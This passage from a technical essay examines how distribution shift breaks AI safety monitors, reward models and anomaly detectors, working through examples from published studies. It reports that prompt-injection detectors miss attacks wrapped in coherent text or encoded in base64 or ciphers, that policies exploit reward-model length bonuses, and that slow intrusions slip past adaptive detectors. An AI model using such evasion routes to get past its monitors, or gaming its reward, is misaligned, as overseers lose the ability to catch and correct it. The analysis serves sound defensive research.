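In the first case, the ranking improved, and the only problem was that the threshold did not suit the level of the benign scores. In the last case, benign documents tended to score higher than attacks, so no threshold could have made the detector work.

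Biswas goes too far in describing the middle case as a pure failure of the threshold because an AUROC of 0.909 still looks respectable. If the scores were normal with equal spread, that AUROC would allow a detection rate of only about 33% at 1% false positives. Resetting the threshold would improve on the 19.5% of attacks the judge caught, but it would still miss most of them.

In a further experiment on ProtectAI-v2, Biswas placed the same attack instructions in 600 characters of either meaningless padding or a coherent, harmless document. The average estimated probability of an attack was 0.600 with the padding and 0.007 with the document. Length alone therefore can't explain ProtectAI-v2's drop, although it can explain the averaged probe's. The result suggests that coherent surrounding text lowered the attack's score.

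The paper's main finding is that the detectors assigned very low probabilities to the attacks they missed. This is nearly automatic for the three released detectors, because their thresholds lay between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack that passed had an estimated probability below 3%.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that, in general, thresholds fail before rankings do. They trained a classifier to recognise harmful intent from the attention patterns of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested it on reworded, translated and jailbreak-style prompts. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak-style prompts, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850. At the old threshold, the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.925 to 0.559.

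These figures don't support the conclusion very well. F1 depends on how common harmful prompts are, so a fall in F1 isn't comparable with a fall in AUROC. When Luo and colleagues adjusted the threshold using labelled WildJailbreak prompts, F1 rose only to 0.664, recovering less than a third of the loss.

Much of the threshold's error also seems to predate the shift. The classifier's outputs were poor estimates of probability even on the original data. After Luo and colleagues recalibrated them using only the original data, F1 on WildJailbreak was 0.667, close to the 0.678 achieved with the best possible threshold. In econometric terms, much of the problem was misspecification, which the developers could have found before deployment.

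A threshold based only on benign prompts, like Shire and Kim's, worked well on reworded prompts. On WildJailbreak it caught 3% of the harmful prompts, whereas a threshold chosen with knowledge of the new data would have caught 25%. Even a carefully set false-positive rate offers little protection when the benign traffic also changes.

Luo and colleagues also found that a test in which only the attacks change form can hide a complete loss of ranking. They rewrote prompts in base64 and two simple ciphers, which turn text into unreadable strings. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89, which looks like a modest loss. When they encoded the benign prompts as well, it fell to about 0.5. The classifier had been recognising the encoding, which a simple statistic of how varied the characters are could also do almost perfectly.

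Validation on the original data did not show which classifiers would perform well on shifted data. Logistic regression and a method based on decision trees both had an AUROC of about 0.98 on the original data, but they averaged 0.55 and 0.75, respectively, across the shifted datasets.

### Inputs or outcomes?

Outside AI safety, statisticians have developed ways to divide a classifier's loss of performance between types of shift. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate changes in the inputs from changes in the outcome for a given input. Let $P$ be the population that supplied the training data and $Q$ the new one. $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ are the model's average losses on input $x$ in each population. $S$ is a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. The rise in the average loss is then

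$$\big(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big) + E_S[R_Q-R_P] + \big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first term is the loss from more frequent inputs of the kind that were already difficult in the training population. The last term is the loss from inputs that were rare or absent in that population. Both are effects of input shift. The middle term is the loss from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, with the inputs held fixed.

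Suppose 80% of the training cases are easy and 20% are hard, while in the new population 20% are easy and 80% are hard. The error rate also rises from 10% to 15% on easy cases and from 30% to 35% on hard ones, so the overall error rate goes from 14% to 31%. The formula that Cai and colleagues use splits this 17-point increase into three parts, using a shared distribution that here gives easy and hard cases equal weight. Moving from the training mix to the shared distribution, at the old error rates, adds 6 points and brings the error to 20%. Switching to the new error rates adds 5 points, and moving from the shared distribution to the new population's mix adds the last 6.

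Cai and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. They trained it in West Virginia, where it was right 70% of the time, and applied it in Maryland, where it was right 61% of the time. The change in outcomes for given inputs accounted for 6.3 points of the drop in accuracy, with a standard error of about 1. The two terms for changes in the inputs accounted for 0.8 and 1.4 points.

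The researchers created this shift deliberately by withholding data on education. People in Maryland have more education on average, and education affects employment, so people with identical inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia training data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The difference between the states is largely an input shift if education is among the inputs, but counts as a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if it is left out.

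A second example makes the same point with satellite images. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classify land use, using the same images and labels for both and testing them on images from later years. The ordinary network lost 7.4 points of accuracy, and the method attributed the whole loss to shifts in the network's internal features. The other network, which had learned features that look alike in old and new images, lost 7.0 points. The method attributed 5.3 of those points to a change in how the outcome depends on the features.

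### Which shift does more damage?

Larger comparisons on tabular data have not resolved this question. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared TabPFN v2, a neural network that makes predictions from tables without further training, with models such as decision-tree ensembles. They used datasets from WhyShift and TableShift, two public collections of datasets with distribution shifts. Where TabPFN v2 did worse, they attribute this mainly to changes in how the outcome depends on the inputs, and they recommend it for cases where only the inputs shift. Their results do not show how often either kind of shift occurs.

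Cai and colleagues' examples are mixed. In one, they trained the employment model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone, and unfamiliar inputs accounted for 17.2 of the 17.4 points lost. They chose this shift themselves too, to check that the method would find it.

Sometimes the data can't settle the question even in principle. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, give an example with two variables. In one world, $Y$ has a mean of $\mu$ and $X$ is $Y$ plus noise. In the other, $X$ has a mean of $\mu$ and $Y$ is $X$ plus noise. A model predicts $Y$ as $\phi X$. If the mean moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$, its squared error grows in both worlds by

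$$(1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$$

With $\phi = 0.5$ and a mean that moves from 0 to 2, the increase is 1 in both worlds. Zhang and colleagues want to attribute it to $Y$ in the first world and to $X$ in the second, which requires knowing which variable causes the other.

### An intercept or a slope

Even clear evidence that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed would not test the econometric claim, because the middle term in the decomposition doesn't distinguish a shift in the mean from a slope break. In the earlier regression example, each kind of change doubled the squared error without any change in the inputs, so the method of Cai and colleagues would assign the whole increase to the middle term in both cases.

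In Zhang and colleagues' first world, only the intercept changes. If the noise and $Y$ both have a variance of 1, the best prediction of $Y$ from $X$ is $X/2 + \mu/2$. When $\mu$ moves from 0 to 2, the constant rises by 1 and the slope stays at one half. Label shift also changes only the intercept.

A change in a company's usage policy could take either form. If the company becomes stricter about everything, so that the log-odds of a violation go up by the same amount for every prompt, the monitor still ranks prompts correctly, and lowering its threshold is enough to correct it. But if the company starts to allow security tests it used to forbid, and to forbid some kinds of personal advice it used to allow, the ranking is wrong. Some high-scoring prompts are now fine and some low-scoring ones are violations, so the monitor needs new training data.

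In the employment example, the lost accuracy could come mostly from a shift in the mean or mostly from wrong slopes. If more education raises everyone's log-odds of having a job equally, leaving it out mainly gives the model the wrong constant for Maryland. If education matters more for some age groups than for others, the slopes are wrong too. An analyst with a few hundred labelled cases from Maryland could tell which by refitting the constant alone, and then the constant and the slopes together. If refitting the constant recovers nearly all the lost accuracy, the damage came mostly from a shift in the mean.

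## Do mean shifts matter for reward models?

A wrong constant can ruin a monitor, but it often makes no difference to a reward model. Developers mostly use reward models to compare answers to the same prompt, and a shift that affects all those answers equally does not change the comparison. Errors that differ between the answers still affect it, and training a language model on the scores tends to make those errors worse.

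### What pairwise comparisons leave open

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A scores 0.8 higher than B, the model predicts that A wins 69% of the time. Developers adjust the network's weights to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ over all recorded comparisons, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.

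Now add a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$:

$$\big[r(x,y_A)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_B)+c(x)\big] = r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)$$

Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the reward for every response to prompt $x$ changes neither the comparisons between those responses nor the training loss, so the preference data contain no information about $c(x)$. Two reward models can agree on every comparison and still differ by any amount in the constant they add for each prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the raw score as a proxy, not as an absolute measure of quality. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry scores to several attempts at one coding task and re-centres them after every fitting step, because only their relative values matter later.

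A location shift can, however, do the same damage to an outcome reward model as to a monitor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that outcome reward models learn from single answers labelled right or wrong, and output the probability that an answer is right. Adding a constant to the log-odds changes that probability.

### An automatic intercept correction

In reinforcement learning, the language model in training is called the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, samples several answers to each prompt and gives answer $i$ an advantage of

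$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the group. Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every score for a prompt rises by $c(x)$, so does $\bar r$, and the advantages stay the same.

GRPO's subtraction of the group's mean score works like an intercept correction that runs at every step. Forecasters need outcomes to estimate a shift from recent errors, whereas GRPO needs only the scores because it never uses their absolute level. The subtraction also removes real differences between prompts, so if all the answers to a prompt are poor, the least poor still gets a positive advantage.

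*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a weaker version, which subtracts a running mean of the rewards. Subtracting a mean taken over all prompts removes only the part of a shift that the prompts share.

### Two prompts and one filter

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to each of two prompts, A and B. An update to the model then raises every score for prompt B by 1.0.

| Answer | Score before | Score after | Score minus the prompt's mean, before and after |
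|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| A2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| B1 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| B2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| B3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −0.8 |

The rankings within each prompt are the same as before. A developer who picks the best answer to each prompt gets A1 and B1 both times, and GRPO computes the same advantages.

Developers also use these scores to build training sets. In rejection sampling, which *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes among the uses of reward models, they sample many answers, rank them by score and train on the best. If they pool the six answers and keep the top three, they keep A1, B1 and A2 before the shift. After it, B2 replaces A2, although neither answer has changed. With a fixed cut-off of 1.5, B2 would pass along with A1, B1 and A2. Over thousands of prompts, a pooled filter favours the prompts that happen to have high constants.

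Location shifts therefore matter when developers use absolute scores, and ranking errors matter when they compare answers to the same prompt. Developers might use absolute scores to block answers below a fixed score or to send low-scoring prompts to a stronger model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), such uses need an extra calibration step that turns scores into probabilities. A later shift can make that calibration wrong, just as it can make a monitor's threshold wrong.

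### A bonus for length

A bias that differs between answers to the same prompt is harder to deal with. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for every 100 words. One answer has a true quality of 2.0 and 100 words, and another has a true quality of 1.5 and 400 words. Their scores are 2.2 and 2.3, so the worse answer scores higher. Subtracting the group mean of 2.25 gives advantages of −0.05 and +0.05, and training pushes the policy towards the worse answer.

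In econometric terms, this is a wrong slope. After the subtraction, an answer of length $L_i$ still has an error of $\lambda(L_i-\bar L)$, where $\lambda$ is the bonus and $\bar L$ is the average length in the group. The error disappears only if all the answers are equally long. Clements and Hendry found that wrong means are more dangerous than wrong slopes for forecasts, but wrong slopes are more dangerous for comparisons within a prompt.

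The bias can come from the annotators. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators who pay limited attention to each pair and partly rely on a default, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a default perfectly, so the reward model fits the data well but still ranks the worse response higher whenever the default outweighs the difference in quality that the annotators noticed. Without further assumptions, the comparisons can't separate the default from quality, and collecting more from equally inattentive annotators would only give a more precise estimate of the two combined.

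Bias in the reward model's scores does more harm when those scores are used to select answers. If true quality and the bonus vary independently across answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 answers by true quality is on average 1.77 points better than a typical one. Choosing by the biased score gives an answer that scores on average 2.50 points above a typical one, but only 1.25 of those points are quality.

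### Training moves the answers

The breaks Hendry studied came from outside the forecasting models, such as the 1984 change in British banking law. With a reward model, the developers cause the break. They train the reward model on comparisons of answers from an early version of the policy, then train the policy to score highly, which changes the answers the reward model has to score. Econometricians call such a change endogenous because the system under study produces it.

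The size of the change is easy to calculate in a simple case. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, with a weight $\beta$. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use this standard objective. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

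A prompt-level constant multiplies every weight by the same $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so it cancels again. The length bonus doesn't cancel. Suppose the lengths of the reference model's answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 100, and are unrelated to the rest of the score. The bonus of 0.2 per 100 words then raises the average length to 400 words with $\beta=0.1$ and to 600 with $\beta=0.05$.

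Suppose also that the bonus was justified where people made their comparisons, because longer answers were better up to 400 words, but that extra words beyond that add nothing. About 98% of the original answers were shorter than 400 words, so a test on similar answers would show almost no error. The break grows as the developers optimise harder, with the average score too high by 0.08 points at $\beta=0.1$ and by 0.40 at $\beta=0.05$. Subtracting group means doesn't help, since the longest answer in each group of long answers still gets the largest bonus.

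Early experiments, mostly from 2020 to 2023, established the general pattern of overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward gets worse. More recent evidence suggests that a reward model can be good at selection but poor as a training target. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), compares models that score each step of a solution with models that score only the complete solution. The step-by-step models are often better at picking among finished solutions. That advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the policy may exploit their noisier scores so badly that scoring only the complete solution works better.

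### The Lucas critique

Economists have known a version of this problem since the 1970s. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that econometric models consist of the decision rules of people and firms. These rules depend on people's expectations, which depend on how the government behaves. A change in government policy therefore changes the model economists were using to predict its effects.

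His example of inflation and output contains a location shift. Suppose that firms produce more only when inflation is higher than they expected, by 0.5% of output for each percentage point. As long as inflation averages 2% and firms expect 2%, the data follow

$$\text{output gap} = 0.5\times\text{inflation} - 1$$

An economist who fits this equation would predict that raising inflation permanently to 6% will raise output by 2%. But once firms expect 6%, the constant falls from −1 to −3, and the gain is zero. In Lucas's model, the slope also changes if the new policy makes prices more volatile, because firms then infer less from a price rise.

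The reward model corresponds to the fitted equation, the decision to train on it corresponds to the new government policy, and the language model corresponds to the firms that adapt. The analogy is imperfect because Lucas assumed that economists had estimated the old structure correctly, and he attributed the problem to a change in the true structure. In the length example, people's preferences never change. The reward model was always wrong about very long answers, and training made such answers common.

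The analogy fits better if we consider only the features the reward model relies on. Before the policy was trained to score highly, longer answers may have tended to be more thorough. Once training rewards length, the policy can add words without adding content, so the average quality of a 400-word answer falls. This changes the relation between length and quality, as Lucas's argument implies. As with the employment data from Maryland, the type of shift depends on which variables count as inputs.

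Lucas also discussed intercept corrections, in which forecasters who saw a run of errors with the same sign adjusted their equation's constant by the average error. He credited this practice with making the published Wharton forecasts better than those of the Wharton model alone. He had no objection to it for short-term forecasting, but it gave no evidence about what a new policy would do. Similarly, subtracting the group mean keeps training on track when all the scores shift by the same amount, but it provides no evidence that a higher score still means a better answer.

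### A bound on the error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how far the learned reward can mislead. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward and $r^*$ the true one. $D_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of prompts and answers in the reward model's training data, and $D_\theta$ is the distribution that the current policy produces. Then

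$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}[\hat r - r^*]\,\Big| \;\le\; C(\theta)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]},\qquad C(\theta)=\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}$$

The square root on the right of the inequality is the reward model's typical error on its training distribution. $C(\theta)$ measures how far the policy has moved. It is 1 if the policy has not moved and grows with the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

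For the proof, we first write the average error under the policy as an average over the training distribution, weighting each answer by its probability under $D_\theta$ divided by its probability under $D_{\text{train}}$. We then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the factors' root mean squares. The root mean square of the weights is $C(\theta)$.

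Suppose 10% of the training answers are long, and the reward model overrates them by 0.3 but scores short ones correctly. Its root mean squared error in training is 0.095. If 90% of the policy's answers are long, $C(\theta)$ is 2.85 and the bound is 0.2702, just above the actual error of 0.27. If the reward model instead overrates only the short answers, again by 0.3, the actual error under the new policy is 0.03, but the bound is 0.81. The bound covers the worst case, in which the policy moves towards answers the reward model misjudges, and optimising the score tends to produce that case.

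The theorem requires a fixed true reward, with both rewards between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the policy never gives an answer that was impossible under the training distribution, and that the divergence is finite. Tang and colleagues also assume that the squared error on the training distribution is bounded, but this follows from the limits on the rewards.

Even when all this holds, the bound soon becomes useless. If the policy moves the average of one normally distributed feature by $\delta$ standard deviations, $C(\theta)$ is $e^{\delta^2/2}$, which is 7.4 for the 400-word policy and 2,981 for the 600-word one. With a training error of 0.1, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible error, once $\delta$ passes about 2.1. Small changes also compound over a long answer. If 500 tokens each contribute an independent factor of 1.01 to $1+\chi^2$, $C(\theta)$ is 12.

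Squared error also includes any constant error shared by all answers to a prompt, even though such an error doesn't affect which policy training produces. For example, a reward model that overrates every answer by 0.1 would still lead training to exactly the right policy, but its root mean squared error is 0.1. This error affects the bound because the bound limits the error in a policy's estimated value, not the error in choosing between policies. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise labels usually don't reveal the squared error, so developers can't easily calculate the bound.

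It is more useful as a guide to causes. Tang and colleagues show that $C(\theta)$ is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in answers to a given prompt. A new group of users raises the prompt factor. Further training raises the answer factor, and collecting comparisons of answers from the current policy lowers it. Testing the policy on more prompts lowers neither factor, because it makes the average score more precise but not more accurate.

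### Does a loss of accuracy predict a worse policy?

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares accuracy with a measure based on confidence, the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred answer wins. If the preferred answer's lead shrinks from 2.0 to 0.5, confidence falls from 88% to 62%, but accuracy stays the same. Adding a constant to every score for the same prompt changes neither measure.

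Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on pairs of answers, before and after ten kinds of change. Five affected the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five affected the answers, such as synonyms or translation. On chat prompts, only four models showed no significant loss of confidence under any change. Translating the answers reduced confidence significantly in 22 models, while lengthening them did so in only four. The test could miss a bonus for length, however, because it lengthened both answers in each pair, so most of the bonus would cancel.

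They then took five reward models that had done well and five that had done badly, and used each to train two policies from the same version of Llama-3-8B, one on clean data and the other on perturbed data. GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts, and the perturbed policy's win rate measured how robust the reward model was to the perturbation.

| Measure of the reward model | Rank correlation with the win rate |
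|---|---|
| Change in accuracy under perturbation | −0.261 (p = 0.467) |
| Risk score based on lost confidence | −0.881 |

The change in accuracy did not predict the win rate. The correlation was weak and had the wrong sign, since reward models whose accuracy held up better led to slightly lower win rates. But a larger loss of confidence went with a clearly lower win rate. Liu and colleagues similarly warn in their survey that accuracy may not match performance in selection, search or reinforcement learning.

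With only ten models, though, the correlations are imprecise. Their approximate 95% intervals run from −0.77 to 0.44 for the first and from −0.97 to −0.56 for the second, so they overlap. Choosing five good and five bad models by their loss of confidence also makes a strong correlation with that loss more likely than choosing at random would. The policies were trained on chat data from the same benchmark that supplied the test pairs. The experiment gives good reason to measure confidence as well as accuracy, but it doesn't show that confidence would predict the effects of a shift caused by training itself.

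### Training for the worst mix of data

Mandal and colleagues try to make the reward model robust in advance. They minimise the loss on the worst distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the training data, instead of the average loss. In practice, they reweight each batch, so that in a batch of ten comparisons, $\rho=0.2$ removes all weight from the two easiest and gives the hardest three times its normal weight.

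They trained reward models from Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons from other sources. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with standard errors from five runs.

| Training | Reasoning | Difficult chat | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| Robust, $\rho=0.2$ | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
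| Robust, $\rho=0.4$ | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| Robust, $\rho=1.0$ | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

The average gain of 0.6 points at the best setting is no larger than its standard error. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points, about 1.9 standard errors, but in a single run that Mandal and colleagues broke down by subset, most of the gain came from one of the seven subsets. The clearest change is a loss of 2.5 points on difficult chat, about 3.5 standard errors. At $\rho=1$, the average is no better than guessing. At this setting, the method trains on only the hardest comparison in each batch, which may be hard because the annotator made a mistake.

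The kind of shift the method protects against also differs from the kind that training causes. Reweighting can make rare comparisons count for more, but it can't supply comparisons of 600-word answers if the data contain none.

Mandal and colleagues apply the same idea to the policy, with modest results. At $\rho=0.1$, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on one outside test set and from 59.9% to 61.6% on another, and most other settings made little difference. The policy step gives extra weight to prompts whose answers have low scores after the penalty, so it compares scores across prompts. A prompt with a low constant gets more weight even if its answers are excellent, so the location shifts that pairwise training had made harmless matter again. Subtracting the average score of the reference model's answers to the same prompt from each score would remove this dependence.

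## When do anomaly detectors break down?

An anomaly detector fails when normal data change, because it compares each new case with a stored description of normal data. Developers mostly use reward models, by contrast, to compare answers with each other.

### A detector with a fixed centre

Engineers usually train anomaly detectors on normal data alone, because attacks and faults are rare and new kinds keep appearing. The simplest detector measures how many standard deviations a case lies from $c$, the mean of the normal data.

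*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two neural anomaly detectors. One uses an autoencoder, which compresses each input and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder has learned only from normal data, it reconstructs unusual inputs badly, and the size of the error is the anomaly score. The other uses a sequence model to predict the next entry in a log, and raises an alarm if the model gave the actual entry a low probability.

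Suppose the server's load averages 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the threshold is 3 standard deviations. The detector raises an alarm below 25% or above 55%, which happens for 0.27% of normal readings. Then the company moves another application to the server, and the average load rises to 50%. Now 16% of normal readings raise an alarm, and this continues until someone re-estimates $c$.

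Of all monitors, this one is most like Hendry's forecasting models, because its centre plays the same role as their long-run mean $\theta$. If normal data move to a new centre $c^*$, each reading differs from the old centre $c$ by $(c^*-c)$ plus noise, which is the error of a static regression after a location shift.

The distance an anomaly detector measures from its centre grows when the data shift in any direction, whereas a probe is unaffected by shifts at right angles to its weights. If a detector uses 100 uncorrelated features, a shift of only 0.3 standard deviations in the mean of each feature raises its false-positive rate from 1% to about 5%.

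A location shift can also reverse a detector's ranking, whereas a probe's ranking stays the same if the shift moves all its scores equally. Suppose a hidden program that mines cryptocurrency raises a server's load from its usual 40% to 60%, which the detector scores as 4. The company then moves much of the server's work elsewhere, and all loads fall by 20 points. An ordinary load of 20% now scores 4, while the infected server's load of 40% scores 0. No threshold can correct this, but moving the detector's centre from 40% to 20% corrects it completely.

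### Rare anomalies and small increases in false alarms

Suppose a network records a million events a day, of which ten are attacks, and its detector catches eight of them.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.8% |

If the security team can check 50 alarms a day, it finds all eight attacks at the lowest false-alarm rate. At 0.01% it finds about four, and at 0.1% it usually finds none, although the detector still flags eight. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded from this kind of calculation that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

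A small shift is enough to cause such an increase. If the detector flags only high scores and the scores for normal data follow a normal distribution, a rise in their mean of 0.55 standard deviations multiplies the false alarm rate by ten, from 0.001% to 0.01%. A rise of 1.2 standard deviations multiplies it by a hundred.

### The dilemma of adaptation

An obvious remedy is to let the centre follow the data. After each reading, the detector moves its centre a tenth of the way towards it:

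$$c_t = c_{t-1} + 0.1\,(x_t - c_{t-1})$$

After $n$ readings, the centre has absorbed a share $1-0.9^n$ of a lasting shift, which is 52% after seven.

Suppose, ignoring noise, that the server's load jumps from 40% to 60% and stays there. The first three readings raise alarms. By the fourth, the detector's centre has reached 45.4%, the reading is only 2.9 standard deviations away, and the alarms stop. If a new application caused the jump, the company gets three false alarms instead of an endless run of them. But if the cause was the mining program, the company gets three correct alarms and then none while the program keeps running. When somebody removes the program, the load drops to 40% and the detector raises alarms about a healthy server.

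With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the alarms last for 29 readings, whether the change is harmless or not. A fast-moving centre can also miss a gradual change. If an intruder raises the load by half a percentage point per reading, the load stays only about one standard deviation above a centre with a weight of 0.1, so it can go from 40% to 90% in 100 readings with only two or three scattered alarms.

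Security researchers have long known about this dilemma. *Comprehensive Security Framework for Global Threads Analysis* (2009) warns that a model becomes outdated and produces false alerts if it doesn't learn, but misses gradual changes if it learns too fast. In *Diffusion-Induced Spatial Attention Overlapping Community Detection* (2026), a score measured relative to recent behaviour missed parts of longer anomalies in tests on network traffic because, in the paper's words, "the anomaly phase becomes the new normal".

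Forecasters also have to tell a one-off outlier from the start of a location shift, which they can do by waiting for more errors or using a formal test. The operator of a detector can do the same, but the result is less useful because the operator wants to adapt only to harmless shifts, while a forecaster wants to adapt to every lasting shift, whatever its cause. A lasting fault can produce exactly the same readings as a lasting harmless change, so Han and colleagues conclude that somebody has to label at least some of the new data.

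*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending alarms after a regime change and retraining on data that represent the new normal conditions. This stops the false alarms, but it leaves the system unmonitored until retraining is finished, and someone has to know that the new conditions are normal. The advice is safer when operators record deliberate changes, such as a new machine setting, and schedule retraining to match. They then know when and why the break happened, as they would with a planned update to a language model.

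### Drift in security detectors

Network traffic provides some of the longest records. Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022), in *AnoShift*, used ten years of traffic to 348 honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attackers) at Kyoto University. They trained eleven detectors on data from 2006 to 2010, then measured AUROC on held-out traffic from those years and on traffic from two later periods.

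| Detector | 2006–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD (distance from a learned centre) | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
| Local outlier factor (density of nearby cases) | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.350 |
| Autoencoder | 0.810 | 0.441 | 0.200 |
| COPOD (tail probabilities) | 0.856 | 0.542 | 0.504 |

Ten of the eleven detectors ended below 0.5, and COPOD, the best in the last period, was no better than chance. The autoencoder scored 0.2, which means it rated the normal connection as more unusual than the attack in four out of five pairs. Dragoi and colleagues found that normal traffic in 2014–15 lay far from the normal traffic of the training years, while the attacks had come to resemble it. This is the same reversal as in the server example, but in real data. One likely cause is that the share of DNS traffic, which looks up internet addresses, jumped from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

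Honeypots are an extreme case, because attacks made up 89.5% of the traffic and few networks change so abruptly. We can therefore infer little from the detectors' failure about how quickly a detector would get worse on an ordinary office network. The failure does show that a change in normal data can ruin a detector's ranking as well as its false-positive rate.

Han and colleagues tested whether retraining helps, partly on the same Kyoto data. Their method, OWAD, compares the distributions of old and new scores and picks the new cases that best explain the difference. Analysts label these cases, and OWAD updates the detector on the normal ones while penalizing changes to the parameters that matter most for old data that are still valid. A single update, with labels for at most 30% of the new cases, raised AUROC in the third test period by 0.22, to 0.75. Ordinary retraining with the same number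 of labels reached 0.72.

The choice of cases mattered more for supercomputer logs. In the third period, the unchanged detector raised 6,585 false alarms and missed 39 anomalies. Ordinary retraining reduced the false alarms to 6,213, while OWAD reduced them to 2,519 and missed 35 anomalies. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) has since applied the same kind of shift test to a detector trained on both normal traffic and attacks.

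Han and colleagues also installed OWAD on the control-system logs of three devices in an electric power network. They updated the detectors for devices B and C in week 9.

| Device | False alarms, week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | no update |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

On devices B and C, false alarms jumped sharply and stayed high, as the fixed-centre account predicts. Updating the detectors removed more than 90% of them. But these figures count only false alarms, so they can't show whether the updated detectors had also learned to accept a real fault. On device A, false alarms rose more than fivefold, yet the shift test was not significant (p = 0.257). That test, like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on updated language models, compares whole distributions, while alarms depend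 on the tail.

### Warnings before a robot fails

Labeling data takes analysts' time in network security, but a robot's operators can usually see whether it completed its task. This makes robots a good setting for comparing a new threshold with retraining. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. Several groups have built monitors that use these models' hidden states to warn of coming failures. Most of these monitors are trained on failures as well as successes, so they are closer to probes than to pure anomaly detectors.

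Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ran the openly available model OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 100 episodes per condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the model's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear probe on such episodes to recognise the last steps before a failure. In failed episodes with the rectangle, the probe separated those steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. The AUROC fell to 0.689 when they moved the camera image instead and did not refit the probe.

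The 0.972 baseline is too optimistic because the training and test episodes started from the same positions with the same random seed. Frequent alarms were a problem even without a visual shift. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed episodes, and on those same episodes the monitor issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA also fails often with a clear view. They did not try recalibrating or retraining the monitor after a shift, but with an AUROC of 0.689, a new threshold could help only a little.

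### More training data or more calibration data?

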